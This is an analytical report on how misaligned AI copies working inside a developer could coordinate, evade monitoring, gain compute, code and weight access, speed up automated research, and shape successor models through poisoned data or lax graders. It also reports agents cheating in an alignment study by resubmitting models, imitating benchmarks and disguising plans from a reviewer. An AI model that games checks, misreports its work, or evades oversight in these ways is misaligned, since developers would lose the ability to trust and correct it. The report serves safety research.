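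A copy's behaviour also depends on its instructions and what it has read so far, so one that has spent a day reviewing security code might behave quite differently from one writing training data. Amodei points out that models show different personalities or behaviours in different circumstances. He also doubts that training usually produces a model with one narrow goal, since models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from. The copies may not all have the same weights, either. Amodei imagines groups of copies fine-tuned for particular tasks, while Dean expects a developer to run smaller models alongside successive versions of its largest one.

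These differences matter because a conspiracy can fail if even a few copies refuse to join. If one copy in a thousand would report a plot, a plot that reached all 30,000 of Anthropic's agents would produce about 30 reports, and a larger number of agents would produce more. The conspirators could reduce this risk by approaching only copies in situations like their own, but they would then have fewer allies and would need to know which copies those were. The reports would help only if they reached someone who acted on them, and in a company with so many agents, the first reader would often be another AI.

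Sending the messages is risky too. A copy that received a proposal to conspire would have trouble telling whether it came from another copy or from an employee running a test. The company could also read any proposal sent through its own channels. Anthropic says its monitoring looks for behaviour that develops gradually across several agents as well as for immediate threats. But people see very little of the traffic. Mint reports that the monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to humans. Agents may also find ways to communicate that their developer did not intend, as OpenAI's agents did during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

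Some communication between copies will be legitimate and hard to do without. Denain and colleagues expect that copies able to learn on the job could share what they learned, so the whole population would pick up missing skills much faster than people do. A trick for getting round a safety check could spread the same way. No copy would need to propose a plot, and the developer would have to notice the trick among many useful lessons.

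Copies might act together without exchanging any messages. Karnofsky compares misaligned AIs to a population on the edge of revolution, which mostly avoids isolated attacks that are sure to fail, then rises quickly when it sees a real chance of winning. Human rebels have to guess how committed the others are, whereas copies with the same weights and the same evidence might reach the same decision independently. But copies would rarely have the same evidence, and each would have to judge from its own small part of the company's work whether the moment had come. If one copy moved too early, the company could shut down or retrain all of them, since they would all be the same model.

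## Automated AI research and the gap between a developer and the world

A developer with a few hundred thousand copies of a capable model could hire them out to banks and law firms. Under the takeover argument, it would instead put many of them to work on AI research, partly because human researchers are scarce. Meta reportedly offered $100 million signing bonuses to recruit researchers from rivals, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025). Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, told the magazine that the people behind the biggest advances may number only in the "double digits".

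Research by the copies also increases the supply of copies, as in Cotra's story of Alex. Legal work only brings in money, and a company has to wait for someone to make the chips before it can use that money to run more copies.

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that AI research mostly advances by scaling up a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Occasionally someone has an idea as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, but the rest is engineering. Clark thinks AI can do much of that engineering and perhaps all of it, though it can't yet come up with radical new ideas.

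People often call this loop recursive self-improvement. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) notes that some people use the term whenever AI helps at all with its own development, while others use it only when AI does all of it alone. The takeover argument depends on whether the loop is strong enough to keep speeding itself up.

### A model of the software feedback loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the loop with a toy example. One AI runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one research paper a month. After two months and two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the chips can run two AIs. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the third takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes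 only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half. Progress speeds up whenever each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before.

The same idea fits in one equation. Let A be the efficiency of the software and L the amount of AI labour doing research:

growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and at lower values they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. On a fixed set of chips, doubling the efficiency doubles the number of copies, so L is proportional to A and the equation becomes:

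growth rate of A = constant · A^(λ−β)

Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes 30 days, the model gives these results:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings (a 32-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 296 days |
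| 1 | The same | 150 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long (11% quicker) | 121 days |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 73 days |

At r = 3 the doublings come so fast that the model reaches infinity on day 81. Real software has limits, and r has to fall towards zero as the software approaches them. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect those limits just above human level. The first AI able to automate the research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests there is room for improvement.

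Over the first year, whether r is just above or just below 1 matters less than one might expect. The 32-fold gain takes about four months at r = 1.2 and ten months at r = 0.7. The starting pace matters at least as much. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and they guess that a large automated workforce would cut the first doubling to a month or two. If it still took six months, all the times in the table would be six times as long, and the 32-fold gain at r = 0.7 would take almost five years. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), model this initial jump in pace in more detail, along with how far software is from its limits.

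### Estimates of r and the dispute over compute

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. If software has improved at a steady rate, r is that rate divided by the growth rate of effort. For algorithms of all kinds, Eth and Davidson use a median improvement of 28% a year. They measure effort by American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which grew about 7% a year. This gives r = 4, but they advise readers not to trust the figure much.

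Epoch AI's estimates of r, which Eth and Davidson also cite, are more careful. For computer vision, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. These estimates count only gains in efficiency. Eth and Davidson think that new capabilities could as much as double r, and that improvements outside the training algorithm, such as better tools for the finished model, could do the same. They put r at roughly 1 to 4.

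They then cut this to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had more chips for experiments each year during the period the estimates were based on. Epoch AI estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs for its models, and most of the rest went to experiments. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, told Transformer that automating research effort would not by itself produce enormous progress. Davidson called limited compute the strongest objection to a software-only explosion.

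A shortage of compute for experiments lowers λ in the equation. Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work five times faster to double the pace of AI progress, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.43. The loop would then speed up only if β were below that value. The guess covers progress from bigger training runs as well as from software, so λ for software alone could be higher.

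Eth and Davidson's main reply is that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. The AIs could run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. They could also check experiments for bugs before running them and stop the unpromising ones early.

Other research casts some doubt on this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) accepts a 2025 finding by Gundlach and colleagues that improvements in algorithms have mostly favoured very large training runs. If this is true of algorithms in general, small experiments will miss many of the best ideas, and a developer with a fixed number of chips will eventually have better algorithms than it can use. But it may not be, because developers have had more chips every year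 and so had little reason to look for algorithms that do well without more. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace compute in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the result as inconclusive.

Long training runs are another possible limit. Eth and Davidson answer that a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If software became 30 times as efficient, a two-month run could take a third of the time and still have ten times the effective compute. They expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it. That seems right if the early gains need no new training runs, but less certain if they do. On the existing evidence, r could be above or below 1.

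### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much of its research AI does. Its R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 had reached 26% by August 2026, up from under 1% in February according to Mint, and 1% in March according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic derived these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, so they depend on its judgement of its own work.

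The rising share of work done by AI doesn't show how much faster research is going. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged, and that each engineer was merging about eight times as much code as in 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) gave the higher share in its headline and reported that human code review had become the bottleneck. Research progress has probably increased by much less than the amount of code.

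Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the loop. They start from rough evidence that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, including compute, have each tripled every year. On those figures, the loop speeds up only if each doubling of efficiency makes AI useful enough to at least double research effort. A doubling of efficiency corresponds to about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Each point would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

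They put the actual gain at about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's staff went from getting no clear benefit to reporting that Claude made them four times as productive, which averages about 9% a point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, and progress would slow unless the company kept adding chips or people.

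This estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If productivity had doubled over the last 4 of the 16 points, the recent gain would be 19% a point, above the threshold. Two of the paper's authors wrote for METR that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

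Tests of AI working alone give mixed results, which fits the idea that improvements get harder to find. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the training of a small language model. Clark reports that the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, and that a human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach four times. METR used a harder test, the NanoGPT speedrun, which is a public effort to train a small model as fast as possible. People had already made the training about 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR started six AI models from a late, highly optimised version and allowed them up to $10,000 of compute. *METR introduces a new metric* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but so far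 picks only the low-hanging fruit.

Researchers' use of AI is growing much faster than these results suggest. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on such agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. He guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, an unreleased model quickly changed how its developer worked.

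Overall progress shows signs of speeding up, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to AI automating AI research. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. He also reports Epoch AI's view that its index has been rising faster since early 2024, before coding agents could have contributed much. METR's November estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic is stronger evidence, since METR credited much of it to AI. But chips and staff are also growing, and the estimate doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating without that growth.

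Forecasts differ partly because they are about different things. Clark gives a chance of at least 60% that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In a 2025 METR survey, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and experienced forecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Clark could be right and progress might still not speed up much, because AI could do all the research and still be held up by a lack of chips.

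### How the loop widens the gap

Better software can let a developer run more copies of an AI on the same chips. If efficiency rose 32-fold, the 6% of OpenAI's chips that could have run 50,000 to 300,000 copies at the end of 2025 could run 1.6 million to 10 million. Nobody outside the company would notice the increase from its chip purchases or electricity use. Eth and Davidson point out that most proposals for governing AI rely on measuring hardware, and a threshold such as the 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53 becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with less compute.

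Outsiders could also find it hard to tell how capable each copy is. In 2025, the researchers who spoke to Transformer mostly believed that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of their public ones, because investors reward companies that show they are ahead. Davidson expected companies to become more secretive once their internal AI was doing most of the research.

Faster AI progress would widen the gap between a developer and the world even if the delay before release stayed the same. Anthropic had a six-week head start with Claude Mythos Preview. In six weeks, software efficiency improves by about 17% if it doubles every six months, but grows to about 2.6 times its starting level if it doubles every month.

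The time for noticing and fixing problems shrinks in the same way. In the model with r = 0.7 and a first doubling of 30 days, software efficiency would more than quadruple between two of the three-monthly risk summaries that SB 53 normally requires. With r = 3, it would have risen 32-fold by day 73, before the second summary was due. Automated researchers could also work on safety, if the company assigned them to it. In one week in July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its research compute for safety. Of the compute used for research that AI carried out, 12% went to safety. The Business Times notes that the company classed work as capability research if it served safety and capability equally, so the true shares may be higher. But faster safety research would not help people read its results faster, or help a legislature act on them.

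Cunningham and colleagues expect any near-term acceleration to be narrow, greatest where a computer can quickly check the answer, as in software and mathematics, and smaller in messier work. This would help misaligned copies more with getting into the company's own servers, which is largely a software problem, than with running a supply chain or winning over officials. Cunningham and colleagues also think that small differences in technical skill between developers could become large differences in capability, though that would matter less if rivals caught up quickly.

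### If the loop is weak

The takeover argument does not depend on r being greater than 1. Adding a large number of researchers at once would produce a burst of progress, even if it then faded. Eth and Davidson very roughly estimate that the first year's gain at r = 0.7 would be similar to recent yearly gains from better software and more chips combined, but it would start from AI that could already automate the research. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the related possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI had automated all of it.

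The number of copies would keep growing anyway as developers bought chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better models also bring in revenue that pays for more chips. This second feedback loop is slower and depends on power, factories and local consent. Opposition from residents stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

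The Decoder describes a future Anthropic expects, in which AI keeps making research more efficient while people still choose its direction. A company of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks it is already on this path. Such a company would still have a great many AI copies with access to its systems, and its staff would struggle to check everything the copies did.

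Without a strong loop, though, those copies would be only a little more capable than the AI that rivals, customers and governments were using. The staff would have years to study them. To take over, the copies would have to rely on their numbers and position inside the company, against opponents with similar AI. A slow loop also makes Karnofsky's scenario, in which AI has already spread through the economy, more likely than one that begins with a secret lead.

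## What an AI inside a developer can reach

Misaligned copies with only a small lead in capability would have to rely heavily on their position inside the company. A customer's copy has very little of this advantage. The customer communicates with it through a fixed interface, the developer meters and logs the traffic, and the copy can use only the tools the customer connects. According to Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a developer may let a model it uses internally read private code, change experimental code, start training runs and work with other internal AI systems.

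Developers sometimes keep a model entirely internal. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic does not plan to release an internal model that appears more powerful than Mythos.

Stix and colleagues divide the privileges of internal systems into several kinds. Affordances are the tools and resources through which a system can affect things, such as a web browser or a cluster of chips. Permissions determine whether it may read, write or execute. An agent with read access to the training code can learn how the company makes its models, and write access lets it change how the company makes the next one. Privileged access concerns who may use the system, and privileged application concerns what they use it for.

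### Compute and code

An AI working for a customer gets as much computing time as the customer pays for. To run more copies of itself, it would need money or somebody else's servers. An AI doing research inside the developer already has access to chips, because running experiments is part of its job. On the assumptions behind the earlier population estimates, even 1% of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have run about 9,000 to 50,000 copies of a human-level AI.

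*Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney, 2025) warns that an AI could use company servers to run unauthorised copies of itself. In early 2026, METR judged small rogue deployments plausible and expected them to become substantially harder to stop within months.

AI agents also need access to code to do their work. By February 2026, Anthropic was using Claude Opus 4.6 heavily for coding, data generation and other agentic work, according to its report on the model's sabotage risk. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents also did significant engineering work at the other companies METR studied.

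Customers' copies also write a lot of code, but a flaw in one customer's program mostly affects that customer, whereas the developer uses its own code to train, test and secure all its models. Delaney and colleagues point out that the possible damage grows as companies bring AI into code review and security monitoring. Companies already use their models to secure the systems those models run on, according to the LessWrong post *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*. A misaligned AI doing that work would be helping to build the security measures meant to restrict it.

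Permission to change experimental code gives an AI much less access than permission to change the systems that protect the model weights. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report how much AI-written code enters production without human review, and whether a model can increase its own access.

### The weights

An AI can work inside a company without access to its own weights, which stay on the servers that run it. But some research, such as fine-tuning a model or studying its internal workings, involves handling weights directly, and an AI agent doing this research may need the same access as a human researcher.

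A copy of the weights would let a misaligned AI, or anyone helping it, run the model where the developer could not monitor, retrain or switch it off. Delaney and colleagues treat this as different in kind from sabotage, because the model leaves the developer's control entirely. Whoever holds the copy could remove the safety training and start automating AI research separately. They also think outside hackers would find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and perhaps harder. An AI that already works with the weights has a considerable advantage over those hackers.

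An AI that could copy its weights out of the developer's systems might still prefer to stay, because leaving would mean having to find chips, power and money when it already had some of the largest computing clusters in the world. A takeover that begins inside the developer therefore does not require the weights to leave, though a hidden copy elsewhere would make shutting down the internal copies less decisive.

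### Knowledge of the company

Besides information from its training data and the internet, which a customer's copy also has, an internal copy of a model may be able to read how the company tests its models, what its monitoring covers and which weaknesses its staff worry about.

Anthropic let an instance of Claude Mythos 5 see internal Slack channels, documents and the company's codebase so that it could review the company's August 2026 risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The access was sensible, since a reviewer without internal records could do little more than check the report for consistency. It also shows how an ordinary task can give a model a broad view of its developer.

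Companies usually keep sensitive safety information from the public by redacting it. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said its technical employees could generally read the redacted text. An AI agent with the same document access could presumably read it too. Delaney and colleagues advise developers to consider misbehaving AI systems, as well as people, when they decide what to redact.

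Knowledge would mainly help a scheming model, which has to judge what its developer would notice. Knowledge alone would not let an AI move model weights or start training runs.

### Weaker safeguards and AI systems as users

Developers protect public models partly by training them to refuse harmful requests and by using classifiers, separate programs that check the traffic and can block it. Internal versions may lack either protection. Anthropic ran three models without the usual classifiers and misuse monitoring in the 2026 security tests in which they broke into outside organisations, though the models kept their safety training. A helpful-only version also lacks the trained refusals. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much it helped people plan virology work.

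A model's lack of refusals mostly matters for misuse by people, since a misaligned model does not need to be persuaded to pursue its own goals. It matters more for takeover if, as Stix and colleagues point out, AI systems become users of other AI systems. An agent inside the company could get help from a helpful-only model, whereas a customer's agent would have to ask a public model, which might refuse.

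Kwon and Casper describe setups in which one AI decides which others to call, or several work together with little human oversight. They add that some internal users can rewrite a system's standing instructions and change which tools it connects to. An AI user with this access could redirect other systems without changing their weights. Companies have good reasons to allow some of this, because an AI managing a large project must be able to instruct the AIs working under it.

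### Safety research and the loss-of-control scenario

Privileged application gives an AI influence through the work it is supposed to do. Anthropic's definition of sabotage covers a model tampering with an organisation's decisions as well as its systems, if that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Its example is a model altering the results of safety research, "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals", and the company would make the same bad decision in both cases.

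A copy of the AI used by a customer can also get an experiment wrong, but if the customer publishes the result, other researchers can try to repeat it. A developer may act on an internal result before anyone outside sees it. Delaney and colleagues want companies to disclose how much AI takes part in approving training runs, allocating compute and deciding whether to release a model. An AI that does much of the safety work would help supply the evidence for all these decisions, in addition to any influence it had over later models.

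In Stix and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, a company puts an AI with hidden goals to work on AI research and gives it the wide access the research needs. As the results improve, people check its work less. The AI can then use some of its compute, and its influence over the company's other systems, for its own purposes. Each gain makes the next one easier. Because this happens inside the company, outsiders may not find out until the staff can no longer correct the AI.

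The scenario requires the AI to hide its goals for a long time while doing useful work, and to have more access than a careful company would give a single agent. Such a company might let one agent edit training data, another run safety tests and a third maintain servers. This protects well against one faulty copy, but if all three agents are copies of one model and act together, they have the combined permissions of all three jobs. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is for copies to cooperate.

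### Risks from automation and risks from speed

None of these privileges depends on AI research speeding up. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, make a similar distinction. Their paper grew out of a two-day workshop of 20 participants, and they work at institutions that include Tsinghua University, Redwood Research and the Canadian institute Mila. They separate the risks of automating AI research from the risks of rapid gains in capability:

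- Automation reduces human oversight. Misaligned agents or rogue employees could then sabotage safety work, or use the company's compute for dangerous purposes, without anyone noticing.
- Rapid gains leave governments and safety teams too little time to respond. A stolen or escaped model could also go on improving itself after it left the developer.

They set a threshold for each. A developer crosses the first when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers would. Anthropic may already be past this point. If its staff are right that Claude makes them four times as productive, losing it would cut their output by three quarters, whereas losing half the staff would cut it by about half at most. The fourfold figure is probably too high, but any figure above twofold would be enough.

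The second, higher threshold is that AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little compute and help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. "Little compute" means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training. This limit is generous, since 100 times the compute of the largest training run in Epoch AI's estimates by September 2025 would occupy all of OpenAI's chips at full speed for about eleven months. An escaped copy would struggle to get even a fraction of that. Clymer and colleagues are highly uncertain whether AI will ever cross this threshold.

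Before the first threshold, they want developers to understand in detail how their systems are trained and tested, and to be able to detect agents misusing large amounts of compute. Before the second, they want companies to tell their home governments quickly about catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research. They also want security strong enough to stop AI systems, employees and well-funded hackers from stealing critical AI software. They wrote in April 2025 that most of these measures would take more than two years to prepare. If they were right about the thresholds and the preparation time, a company now past the first threshold would have had too little time to prepare.

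### What restrictions cost

Restricting the permissions of AI researchers slows down their work, as Stix and colleagues recognise. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents had to ask a person to approve one action an hour, and each approval took two minutes, the company would need 1,000 people approving requests at all times. Covering the whole week would take about 4,200 employees working 40 hours each, which is more than 40% of the estimated workforce of all the frontier companies combined.

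Other restrictions hinder research much less. Blocking agents from copying weights to machines outside the company has little effect, because few research tasks require it. A cap on compute hinders research more, because it directly reduces the number of experiments. Keeping AI away from safety research has an unusual drawback, since AI would go on speeding up work on capabilities while the safety team fell behind.

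Competition makes it harder to keep restrictions that slow down research. Clymer and colleagues expect market pressure to push companies to hand most of their software research to agents. A company that adds human approvals when its rivals do not will fall behind, even if every company would prefer to be more careful.

Companies do sometimes pause training for safety reasons. In August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that Anthropic had paused training for several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. Most of this training had resumed by then, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic paused the training after its models had already broken into outside organisations, so this is weaker evidence of what it would do on suspicion alone.

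### The developer's advantages

A misaligned AI inside a developer would be working on the developer's own machines. The developer can record every instruction, command and file. It can also withdraw a permission, stop every copy or restore an earlier version, none of which it can do to a stolen copy on someone else's servers.

Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission, in February 2026, that it could not yet defend against sophisticated human insiders. But a developer has more control over an AI than over an employee. It can pause an AI or test thousands of copies of it in invented situations, which it cannot do with employees. It can also keep risky work away from valuable systems. Anthropic ran its security tests on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and reported that no model had copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape.

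Companies have not always used these powers fully. Anthropic said in its August post that it had expanded its monitoring to cover most other internal use of its frontier agents. It was also still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The Next Web reports that the platforms where contractors chat with Anthropic's models had gone eleven months without classifiers to block dangerous content. Those chats involved people rather than autonomous agents, but the gap shows that a safeguard can be missing for a long time at a company that intends to have it.

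Delaney and colleagues expect access controls to protect less well as models improve. They say a developer might think a model is safe because it lacks the means, motive or opportunity to do harm. Lack of means is the reason most likely to stop applying as models become more capable. Lack of opportunity depends on controls that developers must keep testing, and it becomes much harder to show once models surpass people at software and security. Developers would then have to rely more on evidence about motive, which is hard to get from a model that might be scheming.

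Revoking access also becomes more disruptive as the company relies more on its agents. Clymer and colleagues set their first threshold at the point where a company would lose more by switching off its agents than by losing half its researchers. A company past that point would probably still switch them off if it had clear proof of a plot, but might hesitate over an ambiguous log entry. They recommend an incident plan with a less disruptive first step, in which the company restricts the agents' access when it detects suspicious activity and shuts them down if necessary.

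## AI systems training their own successors

Revoking the access of an agent working inside the developer prevents further actions but does not undo what it has already contributed to the next model. A customer's copy has no comparable influence on later models. This influence is the main difference between a takeover that begins inside a developer and one that begins after public release.

To build a successor, a developer has to choose or generate training data and write graders, the programs or models that score the successor's attempts during reinforcement learning. It also has to run evaluations and do alignment research to fix the faults they reveal. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI already contributes to this work. Cotra said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely increasingly on AI for safety, and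 that doing so without enough checking could give the AIs the power to take over.

### Passing on misalignment by accident

A model can unintentionally pass on its faults to its successor. Suppose it has learned to present failed experiments as successes, and the company asks it to write example reports for the next model and grade that model's attempts. Its examples will present failures as successes, and it will tend to reward reports that do the same. The successor may then grade the model after it and pass the habit on again.

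People can remove bad examples only if they can see what is wrong with them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found cases where people could not see this, an effect called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the researchers told one model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then trained a second model on those numbers. The numbers contained no mention of cats, but the second model sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal and began answers with "Purrfect!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers also found it in small open models.

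A fondness for cats is very different from a plan to seize a company, and the first model was only following an instruction. The effect may also depend on the training method. The 2026 paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving a model's original weights alone and training a small set of added ones. If that is right, the risk is lower when a developer trains all of a successor's weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on open models.

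Faulty research could do more damage than faulty data. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a chain of agents in which each helps to align the next. They argue that even if no agent is scheming, the research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. The company would then be confident that a misaligned successor was aligned. They expect such errors because much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

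A successor that becomes misaligned by accident may not share its predecessor's goals. The company would then have two misaligned models, but the first might gain nothing from the second.

### Passing on misalignment by design

A scheming model would try to make sure it benefited from training its successor. It could slip examples into the training data, write a grader that fails to detect certain behaviour, or leave out the test that would expose the result. A human insider could use the same methods to give a model a secret loyalty.

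Deliberately shaping a successor is harder than passing on a fault by accident. The model would have to predict how its changes would affect the successor, and those effects would have to survive the training that other people and agents contributed. The best evidence on whether AI can shape another model in this way comes from attempts to make models behave better.

### The August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers

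In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this during a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to train it out of a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the score and tried again. The agents posted their results to a common forum. They were not allowed to train the model on their own outputs or those of any stronger model, which also removed one way they could pass on their own traits.

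The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 on a benchmark would have closed 75% of the gap. For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined the results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

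The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already reported an agent that reduced sycophancy and political bias with minimal human help.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

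The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' lead also depends heavily on which human result they are compared with. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals 20% on average, but the agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one.

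Another experiment by Chen and colleagues was much closer to the situation in the takeover argument. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures combined, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training.

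That is an impressive result for so little data, though the 65% figure may overstate the improvement. It is a score on Petri, an automated tool that puts models in difficult simulated conversations, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for that score. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

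Still, a weaker model substantially changed a stronger one's measured behaviour using data alone. A misaligned model could presumably use the same skill for its own ends. That would be harder, because the successor would have to hide a goal as well as acquire it, and the misaligned model would have no benchmark for measuring its success. The small dataset also makes checking easier. At two minutes an example, one person could read all 2,400 examples in 80 hours. That would probably catch crude tampering, but might miss something subtler, such as the number sequences that made a model like cats.

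A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, and Chen and colleagues excluded those methods from their results. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer (some cases involved more than one kind of cheating). The disguised plans show that a model may already misrepresent what its training data is for, although these agents were trying to raise a score rather than plant a goal in another model.

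The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that had done the research. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its written reasoning. A model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch.

The study also covers only failures that people already know how to measure, and a competent schemer could score well on all ten. Anthropic has failed to catch problems before release. In its review of the 2026 security tests in which its models broke into outside organisations, Anthropic said that its earlier audits had not indicated misalignment that severe.

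### The misaligned model's own alignment problem

A misaligned model that could help build a more powerful successor might have good reason not to. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), law professor Peter Salib argues that if people cannot reliably give an AI the goals they want, the AI may not be able to do this for its successor either. A more capable successor with different goals would threaten the model as well as people.

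Training a successor with the same rewards would not ensure that it shares the first AI's goal. Salib imagines an AI that was rewarded for making paper clips and came to value bending metal, because that is how it made them. It trains a better AI with the same rewards. The new AI discovers that casting clips is faster, and comes to value casting. It makes more paper clips, but the first AI sees it as a dangerous rival with a worthless goal. The first AI can't simply copy its own goal into the new one, because that goal is somewhere among billions of weights that it may understand no better than its developers do.

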